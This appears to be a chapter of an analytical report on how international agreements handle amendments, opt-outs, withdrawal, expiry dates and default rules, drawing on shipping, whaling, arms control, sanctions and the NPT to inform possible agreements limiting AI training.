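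Adding a new chemical is slower because the parties have to use the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent convention, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 they added HFCs, coolants that warm the climate but do little harm to the ozone layer. The amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022. A government that joined in 1987 could expect tighter limits on the industries the protocol already covered, but it could hardly have foreseen limits on chemicals that do little harm to the ozone layer, so it makes sense to ask for its consent again.

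An outvoted party can withdraw from the protocol with a year's notice, but the adjustment vote works partly because a party that leaves would face the trade restrictions on non-members. Members of an AI agreement could divide decisions the same way, lowering a compute threshold by vote but requiring ratification to regulate something new, such as research on algorithms. A government would accept the vote only if it trusted the majority not to set the threshold at zero.

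### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used to require two-thirds of a treaty's members to accept each amendment before it took effect. Between 1966 and 1973 its members adopted several amendments to their main safety treaty, but none got enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Most governments probably had no objection and never got round to the paperwork. IMO therefore introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds a state unless it objects by a deadline.

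South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reprints the procedure from MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. For most technical rules it works like this:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before a committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. The committee sets a deadline at least ten months away. The amendment fails if, by then, a third of the parties object, or parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
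4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not opted out.

In October 2016, for example, the committee adopted a rule requiring ships to report their fuel consumption. It set 1 September 2017 as the deadline, and the rule took effect six months later. IMO says amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

A state that opts out of a MARPOL amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment only. Parties must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than their own, so a tanker registered in a country that rejected a rule may still have to follow it to unload in Rotterdam. Governments that dislike a shipping rule therefore have good reason to fight its adoption instead of relying on their opt-out.

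### The shipping emissions vote

They did this with the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to set an emissions standard for ship fuels and charge ships that missed it. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft by 63 votes to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The United States did not attend, but over the summer it campaigned against the framework and threatened supporters with retaliation.

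When members met in October to adopt the framework, some proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which MARPOL also allows. Silence would then have counted as refusal, and the framework would have needed acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of the world's shipping tonnage. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the draft's fixed dates were based on tacit acceptance. Under the slower procedure, some requirements might have applied from dates before the framework took effect, if it ever did.

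Members never voted on this proposal. Brazil had just asked for a vote on the framework when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. IMO's lawyers advised that the procedural motion came first, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, an account by the campaign group Seas At Risk. The motion to adjourn passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

Adopting the framework required two-thirds of the votes, but adjourning required only a simple majority. If all 63 of April's supporters had voted for adoption, it would have passed unless more than 31 states had voted against it. But that coalition had split. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* reports that China and India voted to adjourn, while Japan, South Korea and Greece abstained. Some of the states that wanted a delay still supported the framework, so its opponents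 won without having to show that a majority opposed it.

Even if the IMO had voted to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, states with half of the world's shipping tonnage could still have blocked it by objecting in writing. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of that tonnage. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* lists Liberia among the opponents. The tonnage rule was meant to stop small states from imposing costs on the main shipping nations, but it gives a few small states much of the blocking power because shipowners can register their ships almost anywhere.

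In spring 2026 members agreed to accept new amendments to the draft, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026), and set up a working group to settle their differences. The group finished in November without an agreed text. IMO had reserved 4 December to resume the adjourned session and vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that on 30 November IMO gave that day to the ordinary committee instead, so there was no vote.

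Two weeks of UN shipping talks produced a three-page outline of a new package. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares it with the original framework, which had two levels of emissions targets and a fund to help developing countries. The outline starts with a single target path that splits in two at an unspecified date. Companies that miss their targets could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might profit from doing so. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

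IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His worry is reasonable because governments have to enforce the rules on their own ships. But the same argument would apply to almost any contentious vote, and accepting it gives opponents much of the veto that the voting rule was supposed to remove.

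World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames the delay on a handful of countries. That is hard to reconcile with the 57 votes for delay in 2025, though most states that spoke in the November working group still backed the original design. Probably only a few governments were determined to stop the framework, and many others didn't want to defy them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a senior US official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework. Steinberg found that powerful states used similar pressure under the WTO's consensus rule. Majority voting doesn't protect states from such pressure either, because threats work on each voter separately.

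### Objecting and staying

The 1946 whaling convention makes opting out easier. Its commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters vote, and governments then have 90 days to object. If one does, the change is delayed for everyone by another 90 days, during which the others can object too. The delay protects countries from being held to a limit their competitors have escaped, but also makes it easier for one objection to lead to others.

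In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened its access to American fishing waters. Norway kept its objection and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993. Iceland, which had not objected in 1982, left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban, as an objection would have.

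These opt-outs didn't ruin the moratorium. Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year around 1980, while recent commercial catches have been about a thousand a year or fewer. Norway still reports its catches to the commission. Japan, which no longer had an opt-out, continued whaling under an exemption for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify, and Japan left the commission in 2019. It then resumed commercial whaling in its own waters but stopped whaling in the Antarctic, so even its exit had mixed effects on whales.

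The convention had worked much worse when several fleets were competing for the same Antarctic whales. In 1959 Norway and the Netherlands left in a dispute over their shares of the catch, and for a few seasons the whaling countries largely set their own limits. Each fleet knew that its rivals would catch the whales it spared. By the 1980s, commercial reasons or public pressure had led most countries to give up whaling, and one country's objection no longer gave the others much reason to start again.

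The International Health Regulations, which require 196 states to report dangerous outbreaks, also bind states to any amendment they do not reject in time. The World Health Assembly can amend the regulations by majority vote, although it adopted the latest changes by consensus in June 2024. These created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and most governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. The United States did so the day before, arguing that the amendments threatened its sovereignty. It had already given notice that it was leaving the World Health Organization, but its health department said the amendments would still have bound it if it had not rejected them.

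The United States had helped start this round of reform, but a change of government ended its support. The amendments still took effect for most other countries that September. Those countries lost little immediately, because each country that reports outbreaks promptly still helps the rest. The harm would be much greater if the next pandemic began in a country that had rejected a duty to report it.

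### The case for a right to leave

A withdrawal clause is the broadest opt-out, and many treaties have one. In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied these clauses in a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. They looked at how much notice a state must give, whether it must wait some years before leaving and whether it must give reasons. They argue that drafters choose these terms to fit the problem, for instance by making exit slower where members will be tempted to leave. Finke, using 86 of the agreements, finds that roughly seven in ten require at least four months' notice. Six months and a year are common.

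The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that a right to leave can lead more states to join and to accept stricter rules. Suppose a government expects to gain 5 a year from a ten-year treaty, but sees a one-in-four chance that circumstances will change at the start and it will lose 20 a year instead. If it can never leave, it expects to lose 12.5 overall, so it won't join. If it can leave with a year's notice, it loses 20 in the bad case instead of 200, and it expects to gain 32.5 overall.

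The other members benefit when the state joins, but they have to allow for a one-in-four chance that it will leave. That risk may be too great if they must close factories or give up weapons before they see any benefit. Helfer recognised this problem, and thought drafters should make leaving hard enough to discourage opportunism but easy enough to attract members. The threat of exit also gives a dissatisfied state more influence over the rules while it stays, which can help fix a bad treaty or weaken a good one.

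Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, a small number compared with the ratifications in the same period. This shows that exit clauses don't usually lead most members to leave. The comparison is weaker evidence that the clauses attract members, because nobody can observe which states would have stayed out without them. But Daßler and colleagues found a link between exit clauses and majority voting, which suggests that governments value a right to leave.

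### What happened when states left

Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium, and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, two weeks after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it was ending the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

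Other governments disputed whether North Korea could count the 89 days from 1993. They have never agreed on North Korea's legal status, and Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The three-month notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to respond, but it took no significant action until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. A stricter exit clause would probably not have stopped a government willing to expel inspectors. Requiring North Korea to give up the nuclear materials and equipment it had acquired as a member might have helped. South Korea and Japan have stayed in the treaty, partly because they rely on American protection.

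The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, on the theory that neither side would then need more missiles to overcome them. When the treaty was concluded, the United States formally warned that it might leave if the two countries did not agree on further limits on offensive weapons within five years. This is the kind of influence Helfer describes. The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice, saying it needed defences against states such as North Korea. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force.

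Russia's response was milder than critics had feared, and the two presidents had signed a new treaty on warheads a few weeks earlier. But Russia later developed weapons designed to get past missile defences, and in 2018 President Putin presented several of them as an answer to the American withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the withdrawal at least gave it a reason to, and the United States could not restore the old limits by itself.

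The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August. Sixteen days later it tested a missile the treaty would have prohibited.

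If the American accusation was correct, the treaty had already stopped working before the United States withdrew. By staying, the United States would have observed a limit that Russia ignored and that China, which had built up a large force of such missiles, had never accepted. The withdrawal still removed Russia's remaining reason to hide what it was doing. Russia offered a moratorium on deploying the missiles but said in August 2025 that it no longer felt bound by it.

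The landmine convention also requires six months' notice, but a country at war when the notice runs out must remain until the fighting ends. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia. The wartime rule gave them a reason to leave early, since they would have had to stay if Russia had attacked before their notice ran out. Ukraine could not leave, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for suspension.

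These withdrawals weaken the idea that mines are never acceptable. But about 160 states remain in the treaty, and Finland's freedom to lay mines again doesn't make farmers in Cambodia or Angola less safe.

### When one state outside is enough

An opt-out does little damage if the other members' compliance is still useful without the state that opts out. This is true of clearing mines and, as the American exits from the Paris Agreement showed, largely true of cutting emissions. In an arms race, however, each government holds back because its rivals do, so once one rival is no longer bound, the others may be worse off complying than competing.

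One exit can also lead to others. Suppose ten governments observe a limit on AI training and one of them leaves. The other nine differ in how many rivals they will tolerate outside the agreement. The most nervous tolerates none, the next most nervous tolerates one, and so on up to eight. After the first departure, the most nervous government leaves too. That puts two outside, so the next government leaves, and the process continues until nobody is left. If the most nervous government had tolerated one rival outside, no other government would have left. Better inspections or a credible penalty on the state that left could persuade it to do so.

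An agreement on the most dangerous AI systems could fail with a single state outside it, even if no others followed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt must extend to all countries, because otherwise the less cautious developers would carry on. They estimate that an American pause would gain around six months, and a joint pause with China, without enforcement elsewhere, perhaps a couple of years. On those figures, an opt-out for either country would defeat the agreement almost at once. An opt-out for a country with few chips would do much less damage at first, but could attract developers looking for somewhere to train a prohibited model.

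Drafters could therefore allow opt-outs from rules such as those on report formats, where one state's absence does limited harm, and refuse them for the training limit and inspections. They can't prevent exit in the same way. Even if a treaty forbids withdrawal, a government can still break the limit secretly, as the United States says Russia did with its missiles. An open withdrawal at least warns the other members, but the warning is useful only if inspectors stay during the notice period and the remaining members can act before the departing state finishes a training run.

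## What does an expiry date do to an agreement?

A government that withdraws from an agreement has to give notice and usually takes the blame. If the agreement has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless members renew it, the government can instead wait for that date and decline to renew. Negotiators still often use sunset clauses because some agreements would never have started without one.

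### Why negotiators choose fixed terms

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has made the fullest case for fixed terms. Her paper *Loosening the Ties that Bind* models states that expect to gain from cooperating but don't know how they will divide the gains. They learn this from experience and can then renegotiate.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to two states together. One of them will get 13 and the other will lose 3, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Renegotiating costs each state 2 and leads to an equal split. Over ten years, each state faces these results:

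| Agreement | If lucky | If unlucky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 130 | −30 | 50 |
| Two-year term, then renegotiation | 64 | 32 | 48 |

The fixed term lowers each state's average gain by 2, but the unlucky state now gains 32 instead of losing 30. The lucky state accepts an equal split because the other state would otherwise let the agreement lapse. A cautious government might refuse the permanent agreement but sign the two-year one.

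In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) predicts that states will use fixed terms more when they are more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms are more burdensome. A random sample of agreements supported these predictions. Noise weakens the case for a fixed term because it makes an agreement's effects harder to see. If a bad harvest can hide the effect of a trade agreement, governments won't learn much from two years of experience.

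Fixed terms are more common than the well-known open-ended treaties suggest. According to *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement in Koremenos's sample of 234, concluded between 1925 and 2004, has a fixed term. So do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

Many fixed-term agreements are followed by a new agreement when they expire. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A fixed term let both sides sign, and later agreements changed the quotas. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

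Koremenos is generous in counting the end of the coffee quotas as a success. Her argument is that prices had stabilised by then and the United States, which took part because of the Cold War, had won it. But the quotas collapsed in 1989, when members could not agree on new ones, and prices fell sharply. The sample also shows what negotiators chose, which is only indirect evidence that their choices made cooperation last.

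A fixed term can speed up negotiations too. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because they will live with the terms for longer. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2015), Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. Some of that gap may exist because states choose fixed terms for easier subjects.

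Governments often disagree about how long an agreement should last because they expect their power to change. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger loses by accepting an agreement that is hard to leave, since it could get a better deal later. In talks on AI, a government that expected to catch up with the leading developers would therefore want a short term, while one that feared losing its lead would want a long one.

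Koremenos's argument applies strongly to AI, which is about as uncertain as any subject states have negotiated over. No government knows which countries would gain most from a limit on training, or how soon better safety methods might make the limit unnecessary.

### What short terms do to investment and membership

An approaching expiry date can discourage members from preparing for the next agreement. Suppose a country builds wind farms during a five-year agreement on emissions. When the term ends, the other members know that it can cut emissions cheaply and ask it to cut more, while a country that built nothing can argue for an easier target. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and countries that foresee it invest less.

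Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, shows that this loss can make a series of short agreements worse than no agreement. But nobody knows what the right emission limits will be in fifty years. The best term is therefore longer when hold-up does more damage and shorter when the future is harder to predict.

The same problem can help an agreement attract members, according to *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012). In the paper's model, countries first decide whether to join, and those that join then choose how long the agreement will last. If every country expected to join does so, they sign a long agreement. If one stays out, the rest may sign a short one, hoping it will join next time. Members invest little during a short agreement, so the country that stayed out suffers from higher emissions. This makes staying out less attractive,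 and the threat of a short agreement is credible because signing one would be in the members' own interest.

The effect can be substantial. With a term fixed in advance, no more than three countries join. If the members choose the term, a stable coalition can have any size *m* that satisfies both of these conditions:

*m* ≤ 3 + 2*δ*/(*χ* − *δ*)

*m* ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((*χ* + *δ*)/(*χ* + 1)))

Here *δ* is the discount factor, and *χ* compares how fast the cost of clean technology rises as a country builds more of it with how fast the cost of using less energy rises. The first condition, which applies when *χ* is greater than *δ*, keeps members from leaving. The second makes the remaining members willing to sign a short agreement if one leaves. With *δ* at 0.9 and *χ* at 1, the first condition limits the agreement to 21 countries and the second to 40, so the lower limit of 21 applies.

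Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* advises letting the final members decide how long the agreement lasts after they have committed to joining. But Harstad's result depends on technology that takes a long time to build. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) found that when countries can also use clean technology that is cheap and quick to install, the hold-up problem can stop mattering and the large coalition disappears. Colombo and colleagues found that the broad, short-lived agreements in their model can leave every country better off than the narrow, lasting ones.

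In a climate agreement, building wind farms weakens a country's bargaining position because it can then comply easily. The most obvious investment under an AI agreement is chips, and a large stock of idle chips strengthens a country's position because it can start training at once if the talks fail. Short-term agreements could therefore encourage governments to buy hardware that makes a lapse more dangerous, and discourage them from paying for inspection equipment that would be useless once the agreement lapsed.

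### The odds of repeated renewal

Even a small chance of failure at each renewal adds up. If each renewal succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, an agreement survives five renewals with probability 0.59 and ten with probability 0.35. The length of the term determines how many renewals it needs:

| Term | Renewals needed to last beyond year 20 | Chance of lasting, if each succeeds 90% of the time | Chance of lasting, if each succeeds 95% of the time |
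|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 2 years | 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 4 years | 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 years | 2 | 81% | 90% |

Members who choose two-year terms instead of four-year terms have twice as many chances to adapt the agreement or lose it. The overall risk of losing it stays the same only if the shorter term roughly halves the risk at each renewal. That could happen, because a government gives up less when it renews for two years than for four. But for the same reason, it may feel less pressure to settle a dispute before the deadline.

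Real renewals are also correlated. An easy renewal usually means the next one will be easy too, until something changes. The e-commerce moratorium went through many routine renewals before governments began to care about the revenue. So a long record of renewals is weaker evidence than it seems that an agreement will be renewed again, especially for AI, where the value of escaping a limit could grow quickly between renewals.

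### What governments do before the deadline

Members who doubt that an agreement will continue have reason to prepare for its end while still complying. Finke warns that AI developers confident that a limit would lapse could spend its last months preparing for larger projects by buying chips, collecting data and testing their methods on models just below the limit. Members might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Finke adds that lobbyists can concentrate their efforts around a known expiry date.

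Arms control treaties have faced the same difficulty. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited the nuclear warheads on deployed missiles but not those in storage. Each side could therefore keep spare warheads and load them fairly quickly after the treaty ended, as the Russian state news agency TASS pointed out in February 2026.

A deadline also lets every state whose consent is needed make new demands. In 2020 the Trump administration refused a simple extension of New START. It first wanted China to join the talks, and then asked Russia to freeze all its warheads, including short-range ones that the treaty did not cover. That October Russia offered a one-year freeze but rejected the checks the United States wanted. A state may also hold out over an unrelated issue. Brazil's resistance to the e-commerce moratorium reportedly had a lot to do with farming.

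Negotiators can lower these risks by starting talks early and timing each agreement to begin when the previous one ends. Kyoto's negotiators, for example, made its second period eight years long so that it would end when countries expected the Paris pledges to begin. But a government that benefits from the approaching deadline will have little interest in starting early.

An agreement can also end without an expiry date. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models an agreement that either side can leave at any time, and that ends once one side becomes pessimistic enough about how it will fare in future disputes. So when a real agreement ends on its expiry date, the expiry clause may have caused the ending or may only have set its timing.

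### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. It limited the total tonnage of each fleet and allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain.

Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last at least until 31 December 1936. If no country gave notice two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. One country's notice would end it for all five. *Contracting on Time* (2005) calls a contract that runs until one side gives notice "evergreen", and finds that it can encourage investment as efficiently as a series of fixed-term contracts that the parties keep renegotiating.

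Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on schedule. Many of its naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and they gained influence after a 1930 treaty extended limits to smaller warships. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. At a conference in London that opened in December 1935, it demanded the same fleet limit as the United States and Britain. They refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

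The treaty ended because of Japan's ambitions, though Article XXIII determined when. If Japan had missed the date in 1934, it could have given notice a month later and left a month later. The minimum term probably prolonged the treaty, because a Japanese government that wanted to leave in 1931 or 1932 had no legal way to do so.

Finke considers the treaty a relative success and would therefore leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. But Article XXIII did allow each member to withdraw after about the first fourteen years.

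The long notice period also gave everyone time to prepare. Japanese designers were already working in 1934 on the Yamato class, battleships of about 64,000 tons, although the treaty's limit was 35,000. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. Both countries could plan ships without breaking a rule against building them, just as an AI developer could plan a training run during the last months of a limit. But the training run would take weeks or months, while a battleship took years and rivals could watch it being built.

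### New START, 2011–2026

START expired in December 2009, before negotiators had finished its replacement, so inspections stopped for over a year. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, many experts thought the United States had lost "the holy grail" when it lost those inspections. The replacement, New START, entered into force on 5 February 2011. It provided for inspections and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

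The text of New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) set a term of ten years and allowed the parties to extend it "for a period of no more than five years". The Biden administration extended it for the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed, despite a dispute over Russia's imprisonment of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Tandon, 2021, *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise*).

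New START's text did not explicitly limit the parties to one extension, but Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) read it as allowing at most five additional years, and TASS also describes a single extension. After 2021 the two governments could prolong the treaty only by amending it, and an amendment required the same ratification as the original, including a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The cap prevented the two presidents from renewing the treaty indefinitely without going back to their legislatures. The 2002 treaty that New START replaced had no such cap, and the parties could extend it by agreement, according to the text published by Outlook India.

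The treaty had partly stopped working long before it expired. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. On 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty. It said it would still respect the limits, but stopped sharing the data that helped the United States check compliance.

According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep the main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had agreed on nothing when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old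 limits as long as the United States did.

The American government wants China to take part in any new agreement, but China has refused because its arsenal is much smaller. Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, so neither party to the old agreement can easily tell whether the other is keeping to its limits.

The clause had a greater effect here than in 1936. If the text had allowed another extension, the two presidents could have continued the treaty with a short exchange of notes, and in late 2025 both sounded willing to keep its limits. If the treaty had been open-ended, one of them would have had to withdraw from it publicly. But Trump had already withdrawn from two other arms control treaties, and the two governments could still have made an informal promise before February. The expiry date ended the legal limits, but the inspections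 had ended years earlier because of a pandemic and then a war.

### The North Korea sanctions panel, 2009–2024

In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate how North Korea was evading the sanctions the Council had imposed since 2006. The panel traced smuggled coal and oil, arms sales and cryptocurrency thefts.

The sanctions had no expiry date, but the panel's mandate ran for about a year at a time. The Council renewed it fourteen times. On 28 March 2024, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it again, but Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

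Russia complained that the sanctions were outdated and wanted an expiry date for them too, which would have let it end them later by vetoing their renewal. The United States and its allies refused. Russia also had a more immediate reason to want the panel gone, because the panel was investigating its use of North Korean missiles and shells in Ukraine, which breached sanctions Russia had voted for.

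In this case, the panel ended largely because of the expiry clause. If its mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes to close it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the attempt. The panel might then have survived in a weaker form, since Russia could still have objected to new experts or delayed the panel's reports.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, that October, covered North Korean hacking and IT workers. The team doesn't need Russia's permission to operate or publish, and no Russian expert can tone down its findings. But it has no UN mandate, so governments outside the group have no duty to cooperate with it, and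 Russia and China can dismiss its reports as the work of North Korea's opponents.

A similar group could do part of an AI inspectorate's work by tracking chip sales and looking for new data centres in satellite images, but it could not enter a data centre in a country that had just voted to end inspections.

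## Can the rules make inaction keep an agreement alive?

Russia alone could close the North Korea sanctions panel because the panel's mandate ended unless the Security Council renewed it. Drafters can reverse this default, so that a commitment continues, or a penalty takes effect, unless states agree to stop it. Any state that wants to keep the commitment can then block its removal, as in the three-state example once a limit was in force. WTO rulings work the same way under reverse consensus.

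Governments have tried versions of this on nuclear weapons, sanctions and chemical weapons inspections. EU sanctions on individual Russians still work the old way.

| Measure | What happens if states decide nothing | What it takes to prevent that |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1995 | The treaty continues | Every party's consent to end it |
| UN sanctions on Iran, after a complaint under the 2015 nuclear deal | The sanctions return after 30 days | Nine votes in the Security Council and no veto |
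| EU freeze on Russian central bank assets, since December 2025 | The freeze continues | A proposal from the European Commission and a qualified majority |
| EU sanctions on individual Russians | The sanctions lapse on their expiry date | A renewal that no member votes against |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected chemical weapons site | The inspection goes ahead | Three-quarters of a 41-member council voting against it within 12 hours |

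### How a majority made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent

When states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, Italy, West Germany and some others did not want to give up nuclear weapons for ever. The drafters therefore put off deciding how long the treaty would last. Under Article X, the parties would meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide by majority whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods" (Kimball and Rydell 2020, *The NPT in 1995*).

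The parties could not choose to end the treaty immediately, and no single party could block an extension. Under a consensus rule, any of nearly 180 governments could have held out for concessions. The parties had also accepted Article X when they joined, so the decision would bind them without new ratifications.

Canada gathered more than 100 co-sponsors for extending the treaty indefinitely, although about 90 votes would have been enough. But governments understood from the start that a bare majority, though legally sufficient, would not be enough politically, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The treaty had limited means of verification and depended heavily on its members' belief in it.

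Many developing countries feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the extension to new commitments, and the parties agreed on a package. They would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings before each one. They also set disarmament goals, including completing a test ban treaty by September 1996, holding talks on fissile material and making "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals. Arab states led by Egypt had said they would agree only if there was progress on Israel's nuclear weapons, so the package included a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

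In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The decision stated only that "a majority exists" for doing so, which let governments that disliked a permanent treaty stay silent instead of voting for it. According to the Acronym Institute, the same conference failed to reach the consensus it needed for a final declaration reviewing the previous five years.

Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it is still not in force. Talks on fissile material have not begun, and the Middle East zone has not been established. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five recognised nuclear powers can credibly claim to be meeting its duty to pursue disarmament.

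The record only partly supports critics of the 1995 decision, who say it gave away the other parties' leverage. The parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on 22 actions in 2010, as Kimball and Rydell note, so the nuclear powers went on making promises after the treaty became permanent. The other parties had no way to make them keep those promises, and a threat to let the treaty lapse would probably not have given them one. If a country without nuclear weapons had let the treaty lapse, it would also have released its neighbours from their own promises, and few governments would have risked that to punish the United States or Russia. Those two countries have also dismantled many thousands of warheads since 1995, though mostly for reasons of their own.

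### Sanctions that Russia and China could not veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution. Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, got round this with a procedure that diplomats call snapback:

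1. A state that is party to the deal tells the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions return.

The Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution. The drafters intended this, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

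The Trump administration tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, arguing that the United States was no longer a party. The UN did not restore the sanctions. An automatic procedure still depends on other governments accepting that a state has validly started it.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure again on 28 August 2025. They said that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits and obstructed inspectors. They had offered to extend the arrangement if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and negotiated seriously. They also had little time left, because the procedure expired on 18 October.

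| Date in September 2025 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Continue the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 | Delay the sanctions by about six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

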